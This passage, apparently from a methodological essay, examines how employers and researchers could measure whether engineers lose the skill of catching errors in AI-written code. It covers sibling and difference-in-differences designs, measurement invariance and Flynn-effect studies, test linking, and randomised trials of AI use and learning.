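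The estimate of β gives the most weight to siblings whose AI use differs most, and none to siblings who use the same amount. Suppose that in half of all families, siblings differ by 20 hours a week and the effect of AI use is one error per ten hours. In the other half, siblings differ by 10 hours and the effect is two errors per ten hours. The average effect is 1.5 errors per ten hours, but the method gives 1.2 because it weights families by the square of the difference in hours, 400 to 100. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* (Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell, 2022) gives an example in which the true average effect is zero and the estimate is 0.4. The Norwegian decline affected small families much more than large ones, which suggests that such differences between families are realistic.

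If AI reaches everyone at once, few siblings will differ in how much they use it, so the method will have few pairs to compare. It will also miss any harm that siblings share. Suppose both attended the university in the earlier example that dropped its course on access control, and each misses two more errors as a result. Comparing them won't reveal that loss, even if one uses AI all day and the other never does.

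Birth year also distorts the comparison if researchers measure exposure in years. If everyone starts work at 22 and uses AI from 2023 onwards, a younger sibling has a greater share of AI-assisted years only because they were born later. *Problems in the family* (Wilson, Bijlsma and colleagues, 2021) recommends including siblings who were born in different years but had the same exposure. Suppose that in families where neither sibling has used AI, the younger catches 0.5 fewer errors than the elder did at the same stage. If the gap is two errors in families where only the younger trained with AI, AI may account for the other 1.5.

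Sibling comparisons are hard to do in practice because few families have two members who review the same kind of code. A national register might contain enough such families, but registers don't include tests of oversight capacity. Most employers will have to find comparisons among their current employees.

### The same person before and after

An employer can compare an engineer with herself by testing her without AI before she starts using it and again later. The model is similar to the one for brothers, with a person effect in place of the family effect:

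score = person effect + date effect + β × AI use + error

Subtracting a person's first score from their second removes the effect of everything about them that stays the same, including their genes, schooling and early experience. Comparing siblings removes less, because ordinary siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

Comparing the same person over time doesn't rule out the effects of other changes between the tests. She gets older, gains experience and perhaps moves to a different product. She also becomes more familiar with the test's format, even if the cases are new each time. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants were tested without AI before and after a phase in which they could use it. Their scores improved substantially, probably because they had practised the puzzles. Someone who looked only at these two scores might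 have credited AI with the improvement.

As with cohorts, a comparison group can deal with changes that affect everyone. Suppose engineers who start using AI catch 15 errors before and 14.5 after, while similar engineers who keep writing code themselves go from 15 to 16. The estimated effect of AI is

(14.5 − 15) − (16 − 15) = −1.5

Without the comparison group, the loss would have looked like half an error. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the AI users would also have gained one error without AI. The groups can start with different scores, but their scores must have been changing at the same rate.

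Strömberg, Lei and Wu used this approach in a working paper on 26,811 secondary school pupils in one Chinese county. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) reports that they compared changes in monthly closed-book exam scores between pupils who started using AI at different times and pupils who never did. Scores fell after pupils adopted AI. Before that, future users and non-users had followed almost the same trend, with a difference in scores of about 0.2%. If pupils had turned to AI because they were already falling behind, the trends should have diverged before they adopted it.

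Similar trends before adoption don't rule out another cause that starts at the same time as AI use. A first smartphone, for example, gives a pupil access to both AI and games. But adoption sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models, so personal events are a less likely explanation for many of the pupils. Pupils reported their adoption dates in a June 2025 survey. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each app, but nobody verified that they did. If pupils had given dates that were too late, scores would have seemed to fall before adoption, and the data show no such fall.

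By the end of the study, about 80% of pupils had adopted AI. The rest provided a comparison group, but pupils who hold out longest are probably unusual, and if every pupil adopts AI, there will be nobody left to compare with. Employers have the same problem.

Companies can also create a misleading result by using test scores to choose who gets AI. If they give it first to the people who just scored lowest, those people's next scores will probably rise even if AI has no effect, because some of them scored low through bad luck that is unlikely to recur to the same extent. This regression to the mean, which also affects brothers' scores, could hide a real loss of skill.

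Following the same people over time helps only if researchers test their skills. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) discusses a survey by Subramanya and colleagues that questioned office workers twice. Workers who used generative AI more intensively reported more dependence on it, and those who were more dependent reported more loss of skill. But the survey measured what people believed about their skills, and someone who reads that AI erodes skills may start to notice lapses that were always there.

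### Colleagues in one team

Colleagues in one team usually have the same manager, deadlines and codebase, and an employer can give them all the same test on the same day. Comparing heavy and light AI users within a team therefore removes differences between workplaces and between versions of the test. It removes far fewer differences between individuals than comparing siblings does. Engineers in one team may have very different training, and the team leader may give AI-assisted routine work to juniors and difficult changes to seniors.

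Following teammates over time combines the two approaches and helps account for differences in their starting skill. Suppose an engineer who uses AI goes from catching 16 errors to 15, while a less experienced teammate who doesn't use it goes from 13 to 14. The AI user's lead has shrunk from three errors to one, a loss of two relative to the teammate. Comparing only their second scores would hide this loss and suggest that AI does no harm, because the AI user is still ahead. However, the teammate may be learning faster because of being newer to the work, so researchers should compare people at a similar stage whenever they can.

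Teammates probably influence each other even more than siblings do. An engineer who never uses AI may spend the day reviewing changes that a colleague's AI has written, and may have fewer colleagues who can explain how a part of the program works. If AI use leads users to catch two fewer errors and their teammates to catch one fewer, comparing the two groups will show a loss of only one, and it would show no loss if the whole team got equally worse.

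Strömberg, Lei and Wu looked for this kind of influence by checking whether pupils who never used AI did worse in classes where more of their classmates used it. PPC Land reports that they found no significant effect. An employer could run the same check by comparing non-users on engineering teams with many AI users to non-users on teams with few. The school result is weak evidence about engineers, because pupils sit exams alone, while engineers work on each other's code every day. If non-users are affected, the employer would have to compare whole teams that started using AI at different times.

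## Whether a test still measures the same skill years later

Most comparisons of cohorts, of brothers, and of one person over time use scores from different years. They work only if the test still measures the same skill. When its questions go out of date, scores can fall even though nobody has become less able. A comparison group that takes the same tests solves this problem only if the questions have become harder for that group to the same extent. The problem grows as the series gets longer.

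### What the condition requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that people of equal ability get equal expected scores on a test, whichever cohort they belong to:

E(score | ability, cohort) = E(score | ability)

The condition is that people of equal ability have the same expected score, whatever year they were born or trained. A question about the word "gramophone" would probably break this condition, because a teenager tested in 1955 would be more likely to know the word than one with an equally large vocabulary tested in 2005.

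Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers infer it from the pattern of scores. People who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others, and a factor model attributes this to an ability that all the parts share:

score on part j = τⱼ + λⱼ × ability + error

The loading λ is how strongly a part of the test depends on the shared ability, and the intercept τ is the score expected on that part from someone whose ability is zero on the model's scale. Researchers fit the model to several cohorts at once and hold more of it equal across them at each step. They usually start with which parts belong together, then add the loadings, the intercepts and finally the spread of the errors. A model that still fits well after every step has strict invariance. If the fit gets much worse at one step, the cohorts differ in what that step held equal.

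For comparing averages, the intercepts matter most. If the loadings are equal, then

change in average on part j = λⱼ × change in ability + change in τⱼ

Suppose a test has three parts with loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and ability falls by 2 points. If the intercepts don't change, the average scores on the three parts fall by 2, 1.6 and 1. If instead the first average stays the same and the other two each fall by 3, no single change in ability can explain all three results, so at least one intercept must have changed.

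### When questions go out of date

A few bad questions are enough to create a false decline. Take a test of 30 items with a standard deviation of 5. Five of the items go out of date, and the share of people who get each of them right falls from 80% to 50%. The average score then drops by

5 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 1.5 items

which is 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 IQ points. Nobody's ability has changed, yet the drop is more than three times the fall among Norwegian men born between 1976 and 1983.

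Researchers find such items by comparing people from different years who did equally well on the rest of the test. Suppose that, among people who got 20 of the other 25 items right, 80% of the earlier group passed a certain item but only 50% of the later group did. The item has become harder for people of equal ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, or item drift when it develops over time. A real loss of ability would also lower scores on the other 25 items, but people matched on those items would still do about equally well on the remaining five.

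This check can only detect items that have changed relative to others. If all 30 became harder by the same amount, no analysis of the scores alone could distinguish that from a fall in ability.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied factor models to five tests. They used new data for three Dutch tests and reanalysed published results for the other two. The Dutch tests were an adult intelligence test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993). They concluded that invariance across cohorts was "untenable". Some subtests had a uniform bias, meaning that people's scores shifted by the same amount whatever their ability. Much of this work concerned rising scores, so the problem applies to gains as well as declines. Researchers can't simply treat higher scores as gains in the abilities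 the tests were designed to measure.

An apparent decline in French IQ shows how much can depend on whether a test still measures the same skill. Thompson (2015) recounts in a blog post that Dutton and Lynn studied 79 people aged 30 to 63 who had taken both the 1999 edition of a leading adult IQ test and its successor in 2008–2009. Dutton and Lynn calculated that French intelligence had fallen by 3.8 points in about a decade and argued that the cause was biological.

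Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the same data and found a significant decline only in the subtests that mainly measure cultural knowledge. A second study gave the same result, and performance on the other subtests stayed constant. In the five subtests that had declined, about a quarter of the items were significantly harder for recent test-takers than for equally able people in the original sample. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen (correlation 0.95). A biological decline should also have lowered scores on puzzles that don't need such knowledge.

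Even so, the French had lost some of the knowledge that a test-maker in the 1990s expected of them. Whether the loss matters depends on whether anyone still needs that knowledge.

Test items can become harder or easier over time. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* examined items shared by successive editions of the Wechsler intelligence tests. Verbal items had become harder and non-verbal ones easier. Together, these changes hid about 3 IQ points of improvement and produced a false decline between 1999 and 2009.

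### A German decline that passed the check

Some declines remain after this kind of check. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, compared 19,474 German 15-year-olds tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The pupils had 14 minutes for 16 items. Each item showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and the pupil had to work out the rule and choose the two missing elements, with three options for each. The items contain no words or facts that could become dated.

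The researchers measured their model's fit on an index where 1 is perfect, and decided to accept a stricter model if the index dropped by no more than 0.01. Forcing strict invariance lowered it from 0.968 to 0.964, so they accepted the stricter model. Scores had nevertheless fallen, by 0.38 standard deviations in the raw data and 0.34 in the ability that the model estimates. The researchers convert this to between 4.7 and 5.2 IQ points per decade, counting 2012 to 2022 as 11 years. Over ten years, the same fall is 5.1 to 5.7 points.

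The timing of the fall is a reason for caution, because between about three quarters and seven eighths of it came between 2012, when pupils took the test on paper, and 2018, when they took it on a computer. From 2018 to 2022, when the test stayed on a computer, scores fell by only 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, or about one IQ point. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that the change of format can't explain the decline because the test passed the invariance check. That is convincing if working on a screen made some items harder than others. But if it made every item harder in proportion to its loading, the effect would look like a loss of ability in the model. Danish conscripts' average score also dropped when their test moved from paper to computer. The German pupils of 2022 were also about two and a half months younger on average than those of 2012, which might explain a little of the fall.

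The researchers speculate that phones and tablets leave young people less time for maps, puzzles and drawing, which exercise this kind of reasoning. They mention that other researchers expect technology to raise scores. Their data can't show which view is right, and the last pupils took the test before ChatGPT existed.

### Norway's decline, part by part

Nordmo and colleagues looked separately at the figure puzzles, words and arithmetic in the Norwegian conscript test. Until 1993 the overall score rose mainly because men got better at the puzzles. It later fell because scores on words and arithmetic fell. According to a summary of the study, puzzle scores then stayed roughly level, while arithmetic scores dropped below their 1957 level.

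One of their methods let the year of the test affect scores either through general ability, which moves all three parts in proportion to their loadings, or by changing one part directly. A fall in general ability should have lowered the puzzle scores too. Since those scores didn't fall, the researchers attribute the decline to specific abilities and to changes in how the test works. The blogger Cremieux reports in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal across cohorts.

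Alternatively, general ability could have fallen while something else, perhaps practice with puzzles in video games, kept the figure scores up. Three parts are too few to rule this out, because if a model includes direct effects of the year on general ability and on every part, several combinations of effects fit equally well. But the two opposite changes would have had to cancel out for about 15 years, so a change in specific skills seems more likely.

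*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* found that young Norwegians' scores declined even between brothers, which points to an environmental cause. Such a cause can lower scores by affecting only particular skills, without making people less intelligent. A younger brother might have done less arithmetic by hand at school than his elder brother, or never have come across some of the words in the test, and so score lower while reasoning just as well.

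Nordmo and colleagues suspect that the words had become outdated and that Norwegian schools had moved from hand calculation towards mathematical concepts. Failing to recognise a word that has dropped out of use is harmless, and the item should be removed. But if pupils no longer practise long division, they have probably become worse at it, and the lower score is correct. (This does not contradict the classroom studies in which calculators did no harm, since those pupils were still being taught arithmetic.) A factor model of general ability treats both changes the same way, as a shift in the intercept of one part of the test.

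Cremieux concludes that the Flynn effect "is essentially a methodological phenomenon". That may be a fair claim about general intelligence, although the German results are a problem for it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Norwegians' arithmetic had not changed.

### One score for each kind of error

Employers need reviewers to catch specific kinds of error. An engineer who reasons as well as before but no longer notices stale permissions has lost a skill the job requires. If a test covers several kinds of error and researchers fit one general factor to all of them, her loss will look like a fault in one part of the test. They may then correct for it and remove the decline they were trying to detect. They should check for drift among the items within each class of error, and treat differences between classes as possible changes in skill.

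The Norwegian pattern also suggests that losses among reviewers will probably be uneven, and such losses could fail to show up in a total score at all. Suppose a test has 20 planted errors in each of four classes, and the average engineer catches 15 in each class, or 60 in all. Two years later, the average engineer catches 17 in each of three classes but only 9 in the fourth, stale permissions, which let dismissed employees read the company's files. The total is still 60, but the average engineer now misses more than half of the stale permissions.

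A high score in one class may also become a poorer guide to scores in the others. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) found that the correlations between different mental abilities had weakened, so being good at one predicted being good at another less well. Not all data sets show this. If the same happened to reviewers, perhaps because AI took over only some kinds of checking, an employer would have to test each skill it relied on separately.

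### Telling dated errors from lost skill

Planted errors in code can become outdated faster than words do. An engineer who has never used a library that was common in 2021 could miss a stale permission in code that uses it, even though she would spot the same error in newer code.

Sound cases can drift as well. Engineers who read AI-written code all day may find a good change from 2021 odd because a person wrote it in an older style. Suppose a reviewer still flags 80% of faulty cases but now flags 30% of sound ones instead of 20%. Her d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.37, the same drop as for the reviewer who lost sensitivity. She may have become worse at judging human-written code in that style, but the score doesn't show that she is worse at checking AI output. Testers therefore need to check both faulty and sound cases for drift.

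Checking for drift requires many people, even for one test item. If the share of reviewers who catch a certain error falls from 80% to 50%, testing 50 reviewers in each year is enough to detect the change. If it falls from 80% to 70%, about 290 reviewers are needed in each year for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few employers have that many people doing similar work, so several employers would have to use the same test and pool their results.

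Researchers would also need a comparison from outside the test, in case all of its questions have become harder. One solution is to give each year's test to a reference group of people who still write and check similar code without AI, though such people may soon be hard to find. If this group catches the old errors as often as a comparable group did earlier, and AI users catch fewer, outdated questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

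### Replacing old errors without losing the comparison

Keeping the same test forever would make the scores easier to compare but less useful, since it hardly matters whether reviewers can still spot errors that AI no longer makes. But if a company replaces all the errors in the test at once, it can't tell whether a lower score is due to reviewers getting worse or the new errors being harder to spot.

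The usual solution is to keep some items in both versions and use them to link the two. For example, a company might test one group of engineers in 2026 and a similar group in 2028. Each test would have 20 planted errors, 8 of which appear in both.

| Engineers and test | Caught, of 8 common errors | Caught, of 12 other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 engineers, old test | 6.0 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
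| 2028 engineers, new test | 5.2 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| 2026 engineers, new test (estimated) | 6.0 | 7.4 | 13.4 |

The later engineers caught 3.2 fewer errors in total, but some of the new errors may be harder. On the common errors, the hit rate fell from 75% to 65%. Since z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.65) is 0.39, the later engineers' d′ is about 0.29 lower, provided the false-alarm rate hasn't changed. They caught half of the 12 new errors, which gives a z of 0. The earlier engineers' z would have been 0.29, so they would have caught 61% of the new errors, or 7.4 of the 12, and scored about 13.4 on the whole new test. About 2.2 of the 3.2-error drop is therefore due to the engineers' weaker detection, and 1.0 to the harder errors.

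The French statistics office, Insee, faced the same task when it repeated a survey of adults' everyday skills in 2011, seven years after the first. That year, 24% of people aged 60 to 65 had difficulty with written material, compared with 10% of those aged 18 to 29. The gap could be due to ageing or to differences between generations. A second survey could help separate the two only if its scores meant the same as the first, so statisticians used item-response models to put both on one scale. These models estimate each question's difficulty separately from each person's ability, as the calculation above does in a simple form.

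The whole estimate depends on only eight errors that the earlier and later tests share. If one of them caused a famous outage in 2027, the later engineers will recognise it and seem more skilled than they are. The same will happen if colleagues have shared the answers. A tester can prevent this by putting the same flaw into new code, but the new version may be slightly easier or harder, so it's no longer strictly a common item.

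Statistical error also builds up when a company links each test only to the one before. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 in d′, and the errors are independent, five links together have a standard error of about 0.22. Keeping a few of the same mistakes in the test throughout the period avoids part of this build-up. The best candidates are mistakes that both people and AI models have made for many years, such as forgetting that access rights can change. When a mistake must be replaced, the company should first give the old and new versions of the test to the same people for a year, with half of them taking the old version first. The same overlap would show whether a new display or a move to a different computer system has changed the scores.

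### Effort and hidden help

A drop in effort can look like a drop in skill in all of these checks, because someone who isn't trying will do worse on every kind of item. Suppose the 2026 test counts towards promotion and the 2028 test is an anonymous survey. If the engineers could still catch 14 errors on average, but one in ten clicks through without reading and catches none, the average falls to 12.6, a loss almost as large as the 1.5 errors attributed to AI in the earlier examples. The German pupils' scores may have the same problem, because the test was part of an international study and doesn't affect their marks. If pupils in 2022 cared less about it than pupils in 2012, lower effort may explain some of the decline.

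A tester should time each case, reward correct answers, and keep the test's consequences the same every year. It also helps to include a few errors so obvious that anyone who reads the code will find them. If people start to miss those, they are probably paying less attention. Presenting the cases in random order lets the tester see whether scores fall towards the end, when people get tired or bored.

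Hidden AI use has the opposite effect and can make a real loss disappear. Suppose engineers' unaided average falls from 14 errors to 12, but 30% of them take the later test at home and secretly use an AI model that helps them catch 18. The recorded average is

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 18 = 13.8

and the employer sees almost no change. The error grows as models improve and more people get used to consulting them, so it would be largest in just those years when reviewers might be losing their skill.

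Some evidence suggests that remote tests can be trustworthy. *Comparing proctored and unproctored cognitive ability testing in high stakes personnel selection* tested 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces at home without supervision, and also gave them two sets of supervised tests. The unsupervised scores agreed with other measures of the same ability about as well as the supervised scores did. But these candidates also had to take supervised tests, so they may have had less reason to cheat than an employee who only takes the test at home. Results from general reasoning puzzles also may not apply to a code review test, since many engineers already have an AI assistant open on the same screen.

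The Norwegian design is still a good way to check for hidden help. An employer can let everyone take the test remotely, then retest a random sample on new cases in a supervised room without AI. The sample should be random because the highest scorers' average would probably fall on a retest even if they were honest, through regression to the mean. If the sample does much worse under supervision than at home, and harder cases don't explain the drop, hidden help is a likely reason.

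An employer can also look for hidden AI use in the pattern of answers. Before the test, it can run several AI models on the cases and record which errors they catch. Reviewers who secretly use AI should do unusually well on those errors and gain little on the ones the models miss. This pattern is a form of differential item functioning, and it can reveal hidden AI use in a group but doesn't prove that any one person cheated. The method fails if reviewers use a model the employer hasn't tried, or one that catches every error in the test.

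## What trials find when AI help is taken away

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with outdated questions because everyone takes the same test at about the same time. In several recent trials, people who had worked with AI and people who had worked without it then took a test without AI. The AI users did worse in some trials, better in others, and about the same in the rest. The differences between the trials matter for oversight because the AI in some of them is much more like the AI that engineers use at work.

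### Fractions, with and without a chatbot

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. The AI group had a chatbot beside each problem. The chatbot had the solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

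Much of that gap may come from how the researchers decided whose results to count. They left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could copy three answers from the chatbot and stay in. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). Random assignment had made the groups alike, but this bias, called differential exclusion, took most of the weakest people out of the control group only.

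We can estimate how much this might matter by putting the excluded people back. If none of them would have solved any test problems, the two groups would have solved

control: 0.74 × 120 / 163 = 54%

AI: 0.57 × 185 / 191 = 55%

and the gap disappears. If the excluded people would have solved a fifth of the problems, the figures become 60% and 56%. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own.

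Liu and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and designed their second experiment to remove it. They tested 667 people on three easy fraction problems before giving anyone help, and left out those who solved none or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared before the test so that both groups lost something from their screens.

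The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, or about one more missed problem for every five or six people. It was still statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about half a point to nearly 12 points. The gap was similar among people who had solved all three easy fractions (78% against 85%), so the loss wasn't confined to those who were weak at fractions. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

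The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. Each presents two short texts that disagree and asks how one author would respond to the other. After five practice questions, the AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly and the control group 89%. This task is closer to checking AI output than solving fraction problems is, because the reader has to judge whether one text undermines another, but participants didn't have to find an error.

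Part of this gap arises because the AI group skipped more questions. They skipped 8% of the reading questions, counting any they answered too fast to have read, compared with 1% in the control group. Of the questions they attempted, the AI group got about 83% right and the control group 90%. People may also have tried less hard even on those questions, since their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. The researchers suggest that working alone feels harder to someone who has just watched a chatbot finish the same kind of work in seconds. If so, some of the loss might disappear once people have worked alone for a while, but the experiments ended too soon to tell.

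### Asking for answers or asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| None | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, which had no chatbot | 277 | 77% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. In the last two rows, the people who ignored the chatbot practised alone, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. Ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to teach anyone more about fractions than not having one, so these people were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Likewise, those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less motivated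 than those who asked for hints. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy fractions at the start, but such a short test would miss moderate differences.

To compare hints with answers fairly, researchers have to assign the kind of help at random. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in a trial with high-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered later exam scores by 17%. These are relative changes, so if students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the exam, those who had used the chatbot would have averaged about 50. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, writes that nearly 1,000 students took part and that some used a guarded tutor, which encouraged them to work on the problem instead of giving them the solution.

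Students with the guarded tutor did 127% better in practice than students without AI, but about the same in the exam, with no detectable gain. The guarded design seems to have prevented most of the harm. Fan is more cautious and says the result suggests this but doesn't establish it. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were very successful.

Hints seem to have had a similar result in programming. In the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, 275 students worked on a programming task using either an AI tutor that withheld full solutions, ChatGPT, or ordinary web resources. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercises than the group without AI, but neither showed better code comprehension.

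In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change what people asked an AI assistant for while keeping full answers available. In their trial, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on explicit request. Some of the people with the assistant also got metacognitive feedback, which is meant to make people think about their own thinking. After each problem, it described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding.

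People who had the assistant without feedback or any other extra solved 62% of the test problems, and people without AI solved 65%. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 11 points worse to 5 points better, so the result is consistent with both no loss and the six-point loss in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues. Any loss may have been smaller here because fewer than 40% of these people ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in the earlier experiment said they used the chatbot mainly for answers.

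People who received feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for the other AI users. The improvement was significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, but the ordinary 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Feedback raised people's scores to about the level of those who had practised without AI. In other groups, people earned fewer points for a problem if they had asked for more help with it. They used the assistant less often but did no better on the test, so using AI less was apparently not enough on its own.

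The researchers chose at random who got feedback, so differences in motivation are unlikely to explain the improvement. There is weaker evidence that feedback worked by making people ask for fewer answers. Over the nine practice problems that counted, it reduced requests for complete answers by about 0.45 per person and raised test scores by about 0.33 problems. If fewer requests explained the whole gain, each request would lower a person's score by about 0.7 problems, and someone who asked for all nine answers would lose more than six problems on a test that had only six. Either the feedback also helped in another way, perhaps by getting people to check their understanding, or chance made the gain look larger than it was.

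### Programmers who have to find the bug

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives the full results of the trial in which 52 programmers learned to use Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

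Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group that coded by hand, a gap of 17 percentage points. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

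Shen and Tamkin's quiz had separate questions on debugging, code reading and concepts, which they chose because people need such skills to supervise AI-written code. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions, which required people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on code-reading questions. The researchers point out that both groups read code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

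This is the most direct trial evidence on whether an engineer who only reviews code gets the practice that oversight requires. It suggests that reading code maintains the ability to read code, while finding errors is a separate skill that people learn by making and fixing mistakes. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and a 14-question quiz has only a few questions of each type, so the order could be due to chance. The quiz also produced no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the AI users were worse at telling faulty code from sound code, which is what d′ measures.

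As in the fractions experiment, people's scores varied with how they used the assistant. The 12 people who mostly asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. Another 12 relied on it to write or fix the code and averaged about 33%. The lowest scores, 24%, came from four people who repeatedly had the assistant find or check their errors, and they were also the slowest. They may have been struggling already and so had more errors to ask about. But if using the assistant this way lowered their scores, that would be worrying for reviewers who ask one AI to check another's work.

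In the researchers' first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. About 25% still did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, secret AI use makes the two groups more alike and can hide a loss. Even so, the result may not be typical of programming. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found generative AI made people more productive but had no significant effect on learning.

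Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied a task closer to the engineer's present job. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page with a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had a coding agent that edited the files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the lines included in the questions.

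The agent users finished faster and wrote more accurate code, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about the code. They could review every change and read the agent's summaries, but this did not make up for not having written the code themselves. Those who accepted changes automatically or pasted the task description into the prompt understood the least, though they had again chosen to work that way.

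This result fits the engineer who has lost track of the agent's work better than the one who has lost a skill. The questions tested whether students knew this particular program, and those who scored lower might have understood it as well as the others after an hour of reading. The loss still matters for oversight, because someone who doesn't know that a program stores access rights is unlikely to ask what happens when an administrator withdraws them.

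The students also had to add features to their page with only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, probably because they started from better code. Balepur and colleagues report that the agent users did worse once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the first version. That adjustment is risky because the agent had improved the first version. A student who wrote an equally good page with the chatbot was probably a better programmer, so the adjustment may compare stronger programmers who used the chatbot with weaker ones who used the agent.

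### Trials in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of Liu and colleagues. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and the rest could use only ordinary sources such as web searches. Two supervisors watched each room. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had studied without AI got 56% right, and those who had been allowed AI scored 7 points higher (0.28 standard deviations).

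AI access also made students more likely to break the rules during that first test, for instance by looking things up. Excluding the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. A second test about a week later is more trustworthy because nobody broke the rules. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 8 points. Students in that group also wrote better essays without AI that day. The evidence is therefore weaker for a lasting gain than for an immediate one, but there is no sign of a loss.

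Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities have also had mixed results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tool immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). By contrast, the guarded tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial produced no detectable gain.

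The interval is wide for such a large trial because the researchers randomised whole classes, and the exam results come from only 44 class-terms. They also excluded classes whose teacher, curriculum or exam had changed substantially, or whose exam allowed AI. If having an AI tool made instructors more likely to change their exams, these exclusions could have removed different kinds of class from the two groups, much like those in the first fractions experiment. Registering most of the rules in advance prevented the researchers from choosing them to suit the results, but doesn't prevent this bias.

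Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools, but what the tools did may matter more. Many of them set extra practice problems, asked guiding questions or played the part of someone students had to interview, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem before getting the answer. The AI gave students more of the kind of work the exam would test, whereas a coding agent takes coding work away from the engineer.

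Having people do the work while an AI checks it can also help them learn. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measured dimensions. An overseer has the opposite role, checking work that the AI has done.

According to Trattner, AI helped people in a study by Karny and colleagues (2024) make a series of decisions under changing conditions. After the AI was removed, the researchers detected no loss of skill and no sign that people had learned from it. This counts against the idea that any use of AI harms later performance, but the study could have missed a small loss.

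The positive results are not unusual. Contractor and Reyes collected estimates from 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). That average combines very different tools and comparisons, and published studies may overstate the benefits. Fan cites a meta-analysis in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Even so, the claim that using AI generally makes people learn less doesn't fit these trials.

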